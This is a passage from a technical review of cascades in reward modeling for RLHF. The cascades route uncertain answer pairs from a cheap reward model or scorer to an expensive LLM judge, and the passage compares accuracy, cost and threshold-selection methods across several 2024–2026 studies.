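The final reward difference is g divided by u, so the model's preferences become weaker on unfamiliar pairs. For values of u between 1.2 and 1.45, the division shrinks g by 17% to 31% and cannot change its sign, so most of the benefit must come from the judge. The added layer lowered accuracy only slightly, as a version without it scored 0.4 points higher on RewardBench and 0.7 points higher on RM-Bench.

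Xu and colleagues found higher uncertainty on the two benchmarks than on pairs from the training dataset, including held-out pairs. The gap remained among pairs with similar reward differences, so u carries information that the difference alone does not. However, u only weakly predicts individual mistakes. Its rank correlation with accuracy was −0.21 on RewardBench and −0.23 on RM-Bench.

### Which uncertainty a judge can reduce

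A reward model can be uncertain because the two answers are about equally good or because its training data included too few similar examples. In Xu and colleagues' design, a g near zero indicates the first kind, called aleatoric uncertainty, and a high u indicates the second, called epistemic uncertainty. They send a pair to the judge only when u is high, because a judge cannot settle a question on which people disagree but may be more accurate on material unfamiliar to the reward model.

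Suppose a reward model compares two polite replies to a thank-you note, both similar to many training examples, and gives the first a 0.52 probability of being better. A router that escalated close calls would send this pair to the judge, even though the choice is mostly a matter of taste. If the reward model instead compares two proofs of a theorem unlike anything in the training data, it might give the better-formatted one a probability of 0.9. A router that used only the probability might accept that verdict, while one that used u would send the pair to the judge. Jitkrittum and colleagues identified that a cheap model's confidence can mislead when labels are noisy or the data has changed, and u could help in both cases.

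Routing on u also tends to miss errors that the reward model learned from its training data. If the people who labeled that data consistently preferred longer answers, the model will learn the preference from many examples. Pairs that invite this mistake will then have low u, so the judge will rarely see them. u also depends on how easy the training pairs were, not only on how far a new pair is from them. A training pair that the model classifies with a probability of 0.99 adds only about 0.01 to the sum in the formula, while one at 0.5 adds 0.25, so regions full of easy examples count as thinly covered.

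Xu and colleagues compared their router only with random escalation. They did not test a router that escalates pairs with small reward differences, so their results do not show that epistemic uncertainty is a better signal than the reward difference. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) gives some indirect evidence from a setting where a language model is the cheap scorer and human experts are the expensive one. On ChaosNLI, a dataset used to study disagreement between people, ranking items by epistemic uncertainty made better use of a limited number of expert labels than ranking them by total uncertainty, but did no better than a simple rule based on counts. In another experiment, a leading language model judged dice whose true bias was known, and its stated confidence did not predict its actual error. Asking a scorer how sure it is may therefore be a poor way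 to decide what to escalate.

### How a verdict enters the policy update

The judge receives the prompt, both answers and six criteria: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity and safety. It picks the better answer, or declares a tie if it cannot tell them apart. Xu and colleagues convert a win into a reward difference of 2, a loss into −2 and a tie into 0. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a difference of 2 corresponds to a 0.88 probability of winning.

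The RLOO advantage of an answer is the average of its differences from the other answers in the group, so a verdict replaces one of those differences. Suppose the reward model estimates that answer A is better than B by 0.5 and better than C by 0.8, but worse than D by 0.3. A's advantage is (0.5 + 0.8 − 0.3) ÷ 3, or 0.33. If the comparison with D is unfamiliar and the judge picks A, the −0.3 becomes 2 and A's advantage rises by 0.77 to 1.1. D's advantage falls by the same amount, and those of B and C stay the same. A verdict changes only the advantages of the two answers it compares, whereas replacing one answer's score would change every advantage in the group. But the judge's 2 is much larger than the reward model's estimates in this example, and mixing the two scales can cause problems.

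Asking the judge to compare answers also avoids many uninformative ties. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 evaluate 7,000 pairs of answers in two ways. When it graded each answer separately from 0 to 100, 59.8% of the pairs were tied, and choosing the higher grade achieved 21.1% of the possible gain over a random choice. When it compared the two answers directly, 3.9% were tied, and its choices achieved 61.2% of the possible gain. The 500 easy pairs in the sample inflated both methods' results, but both were tested on the same pairs.

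Xu and colleagues' call counts imply that the judge saw each escalated pair in only one order, so their design cancels out the reward model's position bias but not the judge's.

### Accuracy on RewardBench and RM-Bench

Xu and colleagues built the reward model from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta. They trained it on 6,766 pairs from HelpSteer2-Preference, in which people marked the better answer and how strongly they preferred it. They tested it on the 2,985 pairs in RewardBench and the 11,943 in RM-Bench. For each threshold, the baseline sent the same number of pairs to the judge but chose them at random. The table lists the published accuracies and adds recovered fractions.

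| Benchmark | Pairs escalated | Accuracy, uncertain pairs escalated | Accuracy, random pairs escalated | Recovered fraction, uncertain | Recovered fraction, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% | 0 | 0 |
| | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 1 | 1 |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% | 0 | 0 |
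| | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% | 1 | 1 |

Sending uncertain pairs to the judge was more accurate than sending random pairs at every level of escalation. On RewardBench, sending about a quarter of the pairs closed two thirds of the accuracy gap between the reward model and the judge. The results on RM-Bench were less favorable, although the absolute gain was larger (13.9 percentage points, compared with 4.3 on RewardBench). The reward model ranked about a third of the RM-Bench pairs wrongly, and many of those pairs were evidently familiar enough that its uncertainty stayed below the threshold for escalation. On the hard portion of RM-Bench, the reward model and judge together reached 65.3% accuracy, compared with 78.9% for the judge alone.

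When 44.1% of RM-Bench was sent to the judge, accuracy rose by about 24 points in both mathematics and programming, but by 1.5 points on safety, where the judge was little more accurate than the reward model. On RewardBench's chat questions, where the judge and the reward model are about equally accurate, the two combined scored 98.3%, better than either alone. The router must have kept many of the reward model's correct verdicts on questions the judge would have got wrong.

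### How much time the router saved

Escalating only the uncertain pairs reduced time by less than it reduced calls to the judge. Escalating 42.5% of RewardBench took 609 seconds, 55% of the 1,113 seconds needed to escalate every pair. Escalating 44.1% of RM-Bench took 3,007 seconds, 53% of 5,642. Part of the reason is that the reward model has to score every pair first, which took 107 seconds on RewardBench and 518 on RM-Bench. Uncertain pairs also took the judge longer. Excluding the reward model's time, they took 16% longer on RewardBench and 19% longer on RM-Bench than the same number of pairs that Xu and colleagues chose at random.

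A fair comparison should therefore compare the methods at equal time as well as at equal numbers of judge calls. On RewardBench, escalating the most uncertain 24.1% of pairs took 540 seconds and gave 90.6% accuracy, while escalating a random 42.5% took 541 seconds and gave 89.1%. On RM-Bench, linear interpolation between the two nearest random results gives an estimated accuracy of about 78.5% at 3,007 seconds, compared with 81.9% when uncertain pairs were escalated.

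These times depend heavily on the set-up. Xu and colleagues used a remote copy of DeepSeek-R1 that accepted 200 requests a minute, so the 1,270 calls on RewardBench needed at least 381 seconds. A higher limit would have shortened the wait. They measured resource use mainly in judge calls and left a comparison at equal computation to future work.

### What happened to the trained policies

Xu and colleagues then used the cascade to train policies, also starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each policy saw 19,456 prompts once, drawn from the broad instruction collection UltraFeedback, and wrote four answers to each, which gives 116,736 pairs. They evaluated the policies on three tests, all judged by GPT-4-class models. Arena-Hard measures how often the policy's answer beats one from an early version of GPT-4 on difficult prompts. AlpacaEval 2.0 makes a similar comparison with GPT-4 Turbo and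 corrects for length, and MT-Bench grades answers from 1 to 10.

| Source of rewards | Pairs escalated | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 24.5% | 22.31% | 7.47 |
| Reward model only | 0% | 28.1% | 25.40% | 7.65 |
| Uncertain pairs to judge | 6.6% | 28.9% | 26.28% | 7.65 |
| Uncertain pairs to judge | 9.0% | 28.9% | 26.34% | 7.63 |
| Uncertain pairs to judge | 18.3% | 29.8% | 26.45% | 7.71 |
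| Random pairs to judge | 6.4% | 26.5% | 25.70% | 7.71 |
| Random pairs to judge | 9.3% | 27.7% | 25.14% | 7.41 |
| Random pairs to judge | 17.5% | 28.5% | 25.98% | 7.45 |

The best cascade improved on the reward model alone by 1.7 points on Arena-Hard, about 1 point on AlpacaEval and 0.06 on MT-Bench. Its 95% confidence interval on Arena-Hard, 27.6% to 31.7%, includes the scores of the policy trained without a judge (28.1%) and the policy trained with a similar number of randomly chosen judge calls (28.5%). The table shows one policy per setting, and the intervals do not cover variation between training runs.

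The direction of the differences is more encouraging than their size, since uncertainty routing beat random routing in all three comparisons on Arena-Hard, all three on AlpacaEval, and two of three on MT-Bench. Longer answers do not explain the gain, because the best cascade policy's answers averaged 2,167 on AlpacaEval's length measure, about the same as the 2,142 for the policy trained without a judge. But the nine comparisons involve only six policies, so they are not independent.

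Random routing at the two lowest rates produced policies that did worse on Arena-Hard than the policy trained without the judge, even though the judge's labels should have been more accurate on average. This could be noise or the result of mixing the judge's larger reward differences into groups that the reward model had mostly scored.

The study did not train a policy on the judge's verdicts alone, so the recovered fraction for the trained policies is unknown. If such a policy had scored 31% on Arena-Hard, the best cascade would have recovered 0.59 of the gain. At 36%, it would have recovered 0.22. Judging all 116,736 pairs at 200 requests a minute would have taken a little under ten hours, so there was probably time for this run, though it may have been too expensive.

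The training was also short, at only 76 batches of 256 prompts. A judge should help most when the policy has moved far from the reward model's training data, and a run of this length may not move it very far. The escalation rates fit this explanation. A threshold of 1.30 sent 42.5% of RewardBench and 44.1% of RM-Bench to the judge but only 9.0% of the pairs in policy training, which suggests that most of the policy's answers were relatively similar to the reward model's training data.

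So a threshold chosen on a benchmark can also lead to a very different number of judge calls during training. Xu and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold as training proceeds to keep the number of requests within a limit. At the highest escalation rate they used, a batch of 1,536 pairs needed about 280 judge calls, or 1.4 minutes at their rate limit. Judging the whole batch would have taken 7.7 minutes.

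### Other ways to estimate uncertainty

An SNGP is one of several ways to get the uncertainty estimate that a router uses. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) and *RewardUQ* describe the main alternatives, which differ in what they treat as a sign of uncertainty and in how much computation they add to scoring.

| Method | What it measures | Cost of scoring |
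|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble | Disagreement among several separately trained models | One full pass per model |
| Adapter ensemble | Disagreement among small sets of added weights within one base model | About one full pass per set, but less memory |
| Ensemble of heads | Disagreement among small networks that share one language model | One full pass plus the small networks |
| Dropout | Variation when random parts of the network are switched off | Repeated passes, or repeats of the last layer only |
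| Bayesian linear head | How well the training data cover the answer's features | One full pass plus a small matrix calculation |
| SNGP | Distance from the training data in a space of random features | One full pass plus a small matrix calculation |

The matrix calculation takes little compute. With 4,096 features, it requires about 17 million multiplications, while an 8-billion-parameter model performs roughly 8 billion for every token it processes. A full ensemble of five models takes five times as much compute to score each sample as a single model, which matters in a cascade because the reward model scores every sample.

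Small ensembles also give noisy estimates. Hahami and colleagues calculate that a variance estimated from five models has a typical relative error of about 71%, assuming normally distributed scores. By the same formula, reducing the error to 10% would require about 200 models. A router can tolerate some of this noise because it only needs to rank pairs by uncertainty. Adding models would not solve a second problem, which is that ensemble members can agree because they share the same mistake, such as rewarding confident-sounding nonsense.

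*RewardUQ* compared four ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty: an ensemble of heads, an adapter ensemble, dropout before the last layer, and a Bayesian linear head. Its main measure rises with confident correct rankings and falls with confident wrong ones. A ranking counts as confident if the ranges of plausible scores for the two answers do not overlap. The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of heads did better when the training data came from UltraFeedback.

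The choice of starting model had a larger effect. The Bayesian head and the ensemble of heads both leave the language model frozen, and they did much better when that model had already been trained as a reward model on about 26 million preference pairs. With a general-purpose starting model, the adapter ensemble and dropout did better than both because they train the whole network. However, they needed so much compute that they were tested only up to 4 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues started from a general chat model but updated nearly all of its weights, so it is unclear how much a better starting model would help their design.

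*RewardUQ* did not include an SNGP or train any policies, so its results cannot show whether another method would have chosen better pairs for the judge. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) also found no consistent winner among existing methods. On three preference datasets, dropout, ensembles and statistical prediction intervals usually selected more reliable reward scores than random selection did, but their results varied with the dataset and the measure. The paper's own method performed best on all three datasets. Developers building a router should test several methods on samples that the judge has already labeled.

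Uncertainty can also be useful without a judge. Hahami and colleagues derive a rule that lowers an answer's reward when the reward model is unsure of it. If the estimate is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the adjusted reward is

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

where β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. With β at 0.5, an unfamiliar answer with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 gets an adjusted reward of 2. A familiar answer with a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 gets 2.46 and now ranks higher. This discourages the policy from exploiting gaps in the reward model's knowledge and requires no judge calls. It also penalizes unfamiliar answers that really are better, which a judge could have recognized. The paper is theoretical and does not compare the two approaches in training.

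*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses epistemic uncertainty for a different purpose, to choose which pairs to label when building a preference dataset.

### Choosing among reward models by their strengths

A router can also predict which scorer is likely to be right, rather than rely on one scorer's uncertainty. Wu and Lu (2025) do this in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* with BayesianRouter, which chooses one of four small reward models for each pair of answers. The chosen model labels the better answer, and the policy trains on that label with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other without calculating advantages.

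BayesianRouter learns in two stages. Before policy training, Wu and Lu ran all four reward models on 50,402 pairs with known labels. They trained the router mainly on pairs where one model was right and another wrong, so the choice of scorer mattered. Jitkrittum and colleagues recommend a similar remedy, which is to predict the difference between two models.

During policy training, the router keeps a probability distribution over how useful each reward model is for different kinds of pairs. For every new pair, it draws one random value from each distribution and picks the reward model with the highest draw. This procedure, called Thompson sampling, usually selects the model that looks best but occasionally tries one whose usefulness is still uncertain. The router then updates the distribution for the model it used.

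| Source of labels | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single reward model on each test | 61.86 | 56.25 | 64.80 | 74.53 | 57.03 |
| Majority vote of all four | 60.75 | 53.75 | 63.40 | 74.22 | 56.71 |
| Random choice | 58.39 | 52.50 | 61.20 | 73.46 | 56.07 |
| BayesianRouter | 63.23 | 58.75 | 66.20 | 75.66 | 57.39 |

The first three columns are win rates against the starting model, and the last two are accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on MMLU. BayesianRouter was best on all five, although it beat the best single reward model by only 0.4 to 2.5 points. It also beat the majority vote, which needs four reward-model calls per pair instead of one.

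Wu and Lu have no correct labels during training, so they update the router by crediting a reward model when the DPO loss on its label is low. The loss is low when the policy already favors the answer that the reward model preferred, so a reward model could earn credit by agreeing with the policy, whether or not it is right. In a simulation with 2,939 labeled pairs, the router without online updates chose a correct label 87.92% of the time and the full version 88.23%, so most of its accuracy came from what it had learned in advance.

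All the reward models in the pool are small, and the router ignores what each one costs. Wu and Lu leave the trade-off between accuracy and cost to future work. Adding a large judge to the pool would not be enough to make a cascade, because a router optimized only for accuracy would call the judge whenever it predicted even a slight improvement. The router would also need to account for the cost of each call, as in the rule that weighs the expected gain against the cost.

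### A production system with a different router

Later work has used parts of Xu and colleagues' design without repeating their policy experiment. Ma, Shen and colleagues (2026) describe a closely related system in *Adapting Technical-Service LLM Agents with Latent Logic Augmentation, Robust Noise Reduction*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to answer technical questions from customers of a cloud-computing service. A 4-billion-parameter reward model compares each reply with one that an expert wrote, and a 32-billion-parameter judge makes the same comparison with written reasoning, which takes about ten times as long.

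Ma and colleagues decide when to call the judge based on the reward model's score, not on how unfamiliar the reply is to the model. If the score falls within a trusted interval, the system uses it unchanged. Otherwise, it calls the judge and takes a weighted average of the two scores. They chose the interval and the weights once, on held-out data, to match the rankings of a group of larger judges as closely as possible. This method needs no special uncertainty layer, but a fixed interval cannot adjust if the agent's replies change enough during training to alter what the scores mean.

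One of their examples shows why a high score can need checking. A customer asked whether they could audit a single index. The expert had asked a clarifying question, while the agent told the customer to audit the whole cluster. The reward model rated the two replies as consistent because they used the same technical words, but the judge detected that they were doing different things.

The finished agent scored 0.441 on a measure of agreement with acceptable expert replies, compared with 0.337 before reinforcement learning. Ma and colleagues also expanded the set of acceptable replies to each question, which contributed to the increase. The training judge used the same prompt as the models that produced the final scores, which may have favored policies trained on its verdicts. That concern does not apply to the result in actual use, where engineers adopted 46.63% of the agent's replies, the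 highest rate among the systems that Ma and colleagues compared.

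## How much accuracy do cascades keep on fixed sets of answers?

Most experiments on cascades use a fixed set of answers with known correct verdicts instead of training a policy. Researchers run both the cheap scorer and the judge on every answer, then calculate how accurate a mixture of the two would have been and what it would have cost. This is far cheaper than reinforcement learning, and it provides the judge-only result that Xu and colleagues lacked for their trained policies. In these tests, cascades often match the judge's accuracy, but they save much less when the questions are hard.

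### Guaranteed agreement with people

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes an early cascade with a statistical guarantee. Mistral-7B, a small open-weight language model, judged each pair of answers first. If it was not confident enough, the pair went to GPT-3.5, and then to GPT-4 if GPT-3.5 was not confident enough. If GPT-4 was not confident either, the system gave no verdict. All three models are prompted judges, so this cascade has no reward model.

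Language models tend to be overconfident when they compare answers. On AlpacaEval, the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and how often people agreed with it was 22 percentage points. Jung and colleagues narrowed the gap with a method called Simulated Annotators. The prompt shows the judge five choices that one person made and asks it to predict that person's choice on a new pair. The system repeats this for five people and averages the probabilities:

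$$c(x) = \max_y \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} P(y \mid x,\ \text{examples from person } j)$$

where x is the new pair and y is the preferred answer. If the five predictions give answer A probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, the confidence is 0.7. The gap fell to about 10 points for GPT-4, and from 37 points to 8 for Mistral-7B. However, GPT-4's gap was only 11 points when the examples showed random choices instead of real ones. Most of its improvement therefore came from averaging several prompts, not from imitating people.

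The developer sets a target, such as 85% agreement with people, and the method looks for the lowest confidence threshold that meets it on about 500 labeled pairs. It starts with a very high threshold and lowers it in steps, calculating an upper confidence bound on the disagreement rate at each step and stopping before the bound exceeds 15%. If people disagree with 12 of the 100 verdicts above a threshold, the observed rate is 12% but the 90% upper bound is about 17%, so the threshold fails. With 36 disagreements in 300 verdicts, the observed rate is the same but the bound is just under 15%, so the threshold passes. In a cascade, the method repeats this for each judge, using a stricter confidence level and only the pairs that earlier judges passed on to it.

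The method guarantees, with 90% probability, that at least 85% of the cascade's verdicts will agree with people's. Jung and colleagues tested it on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. GPT-4 alone agreed with people on 77.8% of pairs of answers. The cascade met the 85% target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data, but it gave a verdict on only 63.2% of pairs. When they used GPT-4 alone and chose its threshold from the observed agreement rate, without a confidence bound, it met the target in 54% of splits.

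GPT-4 supplied only 17.5% of the cascade's verdicts, but it also processed every pair left without a verdict, so it must have processed about 48% of all pairs. Simulating five people also multiplied the number of calls. Compared with asking GPT-4 once about every pair, the full cascade cost 2.85 times as much. A version with one simulated person cost 0.66 times as much as that baseline and gave verdicts on 60.9% of pairs.

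The pairs the cascade left undecided were often matters of taste. On average, 81.5% of people chose the majority answer on those pairs, compared with 90.2% on the rest. Training a policy requires a reward for every answer, so a developer would have to drop the undecided pairs or treat them as ties. The guarantee does not cover a cascade that has to decide every pair.

### One model that can answer at once or reason first

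A cascade can use a single model. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained versions of the open-weight model Qwen3 to compare answers in two ways. The researchers came from Fudan University and Meituan, a Chinese delivery and shopping company that also supported the work.

They first trained the model on 20,000 preference pairs to give its verdict, A or B, as the first token of its reply. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason before deciding, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a reply in the wrong format. Adding the word "tie" to the prompt switches the model to reasoning. The same network therefore serves as both the reward model and the judge, and it can reuse its processing of the prompt when it switches.

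Two measures of confidence decide whether it switches:

$$C^I = |P(A) - P(B)|, \qquad C^T = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{x \in \text{top } k} -\log P(x)$$

C<sup>I</sup> is the difference between the probabilities of the two verdicts. C<sup>T</sup> is computed from the probabilities of the k most probable tokens other than A and B, with k set to 20. It is low when the model gives noticeable probability to tokens that are not verdicts. For example, C<sup>T</sup> is 6.2 if each of the 20 tokens has a probability of 0.002, and 11.5 if each has a probability of 0.00001.

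The model reasons only if both measures are below their thresholds; otherwise it accepts the fast verdict. Wu and colleagues set each threshold at the measure's average over the training pairs that the model had ranked correctly, and used the same thresholds for every benchmark. The table gives their results for the 8-billion-parameter model. JudgeBench consists of difficult questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, each with one correct and one incorrect answer.

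| Benchmark | First-token verdict | Always reasoning | Hybrid | Tokens saved | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.5 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 39.1% | 44.0% |
| RM-Bench | 80.3 | 88.2 | 87.9 | 22.3% | 35.2% |
| JudgeBench | 65.1 | 72.4 | 73.0 | 6.2% | 9.5% |
| Average | 77.6 | 84.2 | 84.3 | 22.5% | 27.1% |

On average, the hybrid kept the full benefit of reasoning (a recovered fraction of about 1). The savings fell from 39.1% of tokens on RewardBench to 6.2% on JudgeBench because the model was rarely confident about the harder questions, so a cascade saves least where reasoning takes longest. Reasoning took 21 seconds per pair on RewardBench and 32 on JudgeBench, while a first-token verdict took about 0.12 seconds.

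The router sent about 61% of all pairs to reasoning, including 95.8% of those with errors that reasoning could correct. Choosing the same number of pairs at random would have included about 61% of those errors. Of the 5,687 fast verdicts the router accepted, 214 (3.8%) were wrong.

Wu and colleagues also calculate that a perfect router would reach 90.3% accuracy on JudgeBench, compared with the hybrid's 73.0%. Much of that gap probably cannot be closed, because a model that guesses between two answers is right half the time, and no router can predict which guesses will be correct.

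Better training can give a one-pass reward model much of the accuracy that reasoning adds. Skywork-Reward-V2, a one-pass model built on the same 8-billion-parameter base, averaged 83.2 on the three benchmarks and slightly beat the hybrid on RewardBench and JudgeBench. Its developers trained it on about 20 million preference pairs, a thousand times as many as Wu and colleagues used.

### How far the savings shrink on harder questions

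Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested a cascade with a much stronger judge. The cheap scorer was JEV, a commercial service from TypeSafe that reads instructions and two answers and returns a probability for each permitted verdict without writing any text. The judge was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting. JEV cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgments and GPT-6 cost $12.18, 277 times as much. A US government agency and a university center funded the researchers, who worked at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI gave them free use of its models, and they list no support from TypeSafe.

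JEV judged each pair of answers in both orders, and the system averaged the two probabilities. If the more probable answer's average reached a threshold, the system kept JEV's verdict. Otherwise GPT-6 judged the pair without seeing that verdict. In the first test, Li and colleagues fixed the threshold at 0.9 before they looked at the results. In the second, they ran the cascade live on two new sets of questions where they expected JEV to do badly. One was a second set of JudgeBench pairs, and the other came from PPE, a benchmark that pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same model to the same question.

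| Pairs | JEV | GPT-6 | Cascade | Escalated | Share of GPT-6's fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 92.8% | 92.4% | 93.7% | 24.8% | 26.7% |
| JudgeBench (270) | 81.3% | 93.0% | 92.2% | 64.8% | 66.8% |
| First test, all pairs (1,610) | 90.9% | 92.5% | 93.4% | 31.5% | 41.4% |
| PPE (400) | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 67.8% | 69.3% |
| JudgeBench, second set (170) | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 89.4% | 91.0% |
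| Second test, all pairs (570) | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74.2% | 75.5% |

In the first test, the cascade escalated 31.5% of pairs and was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, for 41% of GPT-6's fee. In the second, it had to escalate 74% of pairs to match GPT-6's accuracy, so it saved only a quarter of the fee. The percentage of the fee in the first test was higher than the percentage of pairs escalated because the cascade escalated mostly JudgeBench pairs, which cost more to judge. The published ratios imply that GPT-6 cost nearly three times as much on a JudgeBench pair as on a RewardBench pair.

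The 0.9-point lead over GPT-6 came entirely from RewardBench, which supplied 83% of the pairs and has some wrong labels. In a sample of 400 RewardBench pairs, JEV and GPT-6 disagreed on 29. A member of the research team who could see neither the labels nor the verdicts sided with GPT-6 on 17 of these and with JEV on 5. Some of JEV's apparent corrections of GPT-6 may therefore have been label errors, so the evidence that the cascade matched GPT-6 is stronger than the evidence that it did better.

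JEV's confidence helped to choose which judgments to escalate. In a larger set of 4,850 judgments, which also included checks of factual answers, a cascade with a threshold of 0.9 was right 90.2% of the time. Random escalation at the same cost would have been right 89.0% of the time, and GPT-6 alone was right 90.0% of the time.

Li and colleagues also tried Skywork-Reward-V2 in place of JEV, which is closer to the usual set-up in reinforcement learning. They accepted its preference when its scores for the two answers differed by at least 4, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry probability of 0.98. The cascade beat GPT-6 by 2.8 points on RewardBench at 22% of GPT-6's fee, but scored 6.7 points below it on JudgeBench, even though it escalated two thirds of the pairs. On hard questions, Skywork too often gave the wrong answer a much higher score. This comparison was retrospective, and the rule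 for choosing the threshold was less strict than in the live test.

Li and colleagues asked JEV and two GPT models whether general answers, a kind of material that matters for training chatbots, contained false claims. Without a reference text to check against, all three were right only 54% to 56% of the time, though their average confidence was above 0.9. JEV's confidence did not predict its errors at all, so no confidence threshold could make a cascade accurate on these answers.

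### Choosing a threshold with about 100 labels

A threshold that works on one set of questions can fail on another. Li and colleagues used a different judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, and chose a threshold of 0.7 from 96 labeled pairs, only 32 of which came from JudgeBench. The cascade then lost 4.8 points of accuracy on the JudgeBench pairs in the main test. Their simple selection rule picked the cheapest threshold with an observed accuracy loss of at most two points, a limit that a threshold can meet by chance in a small sample.

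Their safer rule uses a lower confidence bound. For each labeled pair, d is 1 if the cascade is right and the judge is wrong, −1 if the cascade is wrong and the judge is right, and 0 otherwise. The rule picks the cheapest threshold that satisfies

$$\bar d - 1.645\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n} \ge -0.02$$

where d̄ is the average of d, s is its standard deviation and n is the number of labeled pairs. If no threshold passes, the system escalates everything.

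On the 100 PPE pairs that Li and colleagues set aside to choose the threshold, 0.9 lost exactly two points of accuracy. The simple rule would have accepted that loss. The safer rule rejected it because the lower bound on the change in accuracy was −0.02 − 1.645 × 0.141 ÷ 10, or −0.043, and chose 0.95, which lost nothing on those pairs. On the other 400 PPE pairs, 0.95 matched GPT-6's accuracy at 69% of its fee, while 0.9 would have lost a quarter of a point at 60%. The stricter threshold therefore cost an extra 9% of GPT-6's fee for almost no gain in accuracy here, but it protects against worse cases.

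To measure that protection, Li and colleagues repeatedly drew small labeled samples from 1,850 pairs, used each sample to choose a threshold, and tested that threshold on the remaining pairs. With the simple rule, the cascade lost more than two points of accuracy in 40% to 50% of the draws, however many labels they used. The safer rule reduced this to about 5% with 96 labels, and separate thresholds for RewardBench and JudgeBench reduced it to 0.6%. These rates are somewhat optimistic because all the samples came from the same pool of questions.

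The formula has a weakness in very small samples. If the cascade and the judge are right on exactly the same 100 pairs, s and the lower bound are both zero, which leaves no margin for sampling error. But a cascade that loses 3% of pairs would still produce such a sample about 5% of the time. The bound that Jung and colleagues use avoids this problem because it allows for errors that the sample missed. Their bound also limits disagreement with people, while the rule of Li and colleagues limits how much worse the cascade can be than the judge.

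### Cascades that lose to the best single judge

Results are less favorable when the expensive judge is not much better than the cheap scorer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared JEV with three lower-priced language models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, at judging answers against rubrics, which are lists of separate criteria an answer should meet. The comparison used nine sets of human ratings. Rao and Callison-Burch work at the University of Pennsylvania and received US government funding. They state that they have no incentive from TypeSafe or from Perplexity, which makes a second fast model they tested.

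They then calculated how cascades that start with JEV would have performed, choosing each threshold on half of the answers and testing it on the other half. The table compares these cascades with the best single scorer on each panel, either a language model or JEV. The last column gives the cost of a cascade that matches the best language model.

| Panel | Best single scorer | Cascade's gain (points) | Cost of matching the best language model |
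|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem (chemistry answers) | 81.0% | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 79.6% | +1.5 | 15.6% |
| ELLIPSE (essays by English learners) | 29.8% | −0.1 | 99.8% |
| FED-Turn (single dialogue turns) | 70.7% | −7.3 | 45.5% |
| FED-Dialogue (whole dialogues) | 59.7% | −0.9 | 77.9% |
| HelpSteer2 (assistant replies) | 54.3% | −0.9 | 35.6% |
| LFQA (long answers to questions) | 71.5% | +0.6 | 39.0% |
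| USR-TC (replies about a topic) | 70.6% | −0.7 | 47.5% |
| USR-PC (replies in a persona) | 74.6% | +0.8 | 31.3% |

The cascade lost to the best single scorer on six of the nine panels. The largest loss, on FED-Turn, is partly due to the question format. The best scorer there was JEV when asked for a position on a scale, but the cascade asked JEV to choose among labels. Even when Rao and Callison-Burch chose thresholds with hindsight and gave the language models more time to reason, no cascade of these three models gained more than 2.7 points. The language models repeated 96% of JEV's most confident errors, so they would rarely have corrected the verdicts the cascade kept.

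On seven of the nine panels, a cascade could match the best language model at less than half the cost. On ELLIPSE, the cascade saved almost nothing, because JEV matched the human rating only 13% of the time and its confidence did not distinguish right ratings from wrong ones.

These results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues. In their harder test, GPT-6 was 14 points more accurate than JEV, so the judge had many errors to correct. In the rubric study, the accuracy of JEV and a language model differed significantly in only 8 of 27 comparisons, and JEV was more accurate in four of those.

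### A cheap scorer near chance

A cascade can also fail because the cheap scorer is too weak. In *CLM-as-a-Judge*, Nandakishore (2026) tested CLM, an open model that picks an answer by comparing numerical summaries of the question and the candidates. On four sets of paired answers, CLM was right between 47.5% and 59.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

CLM was badly overconfident at first, but a single correction factor reduced the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy to at most about 6 percentage points. It still wasn't useful, because a calibrated scorer with near-chance accuracy has low confidence on almost every item. To keep 97% of the accuracy of the judge, Qwen3-32B, the cascade had to escalate between 92% and 100% of items on each benchmark. On RewardBench, the cascade reached 85.4% accuracy, compared with 84.8% for random escalation at the same rate. On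 RM-Bench, it did slightly worse than random escalation.

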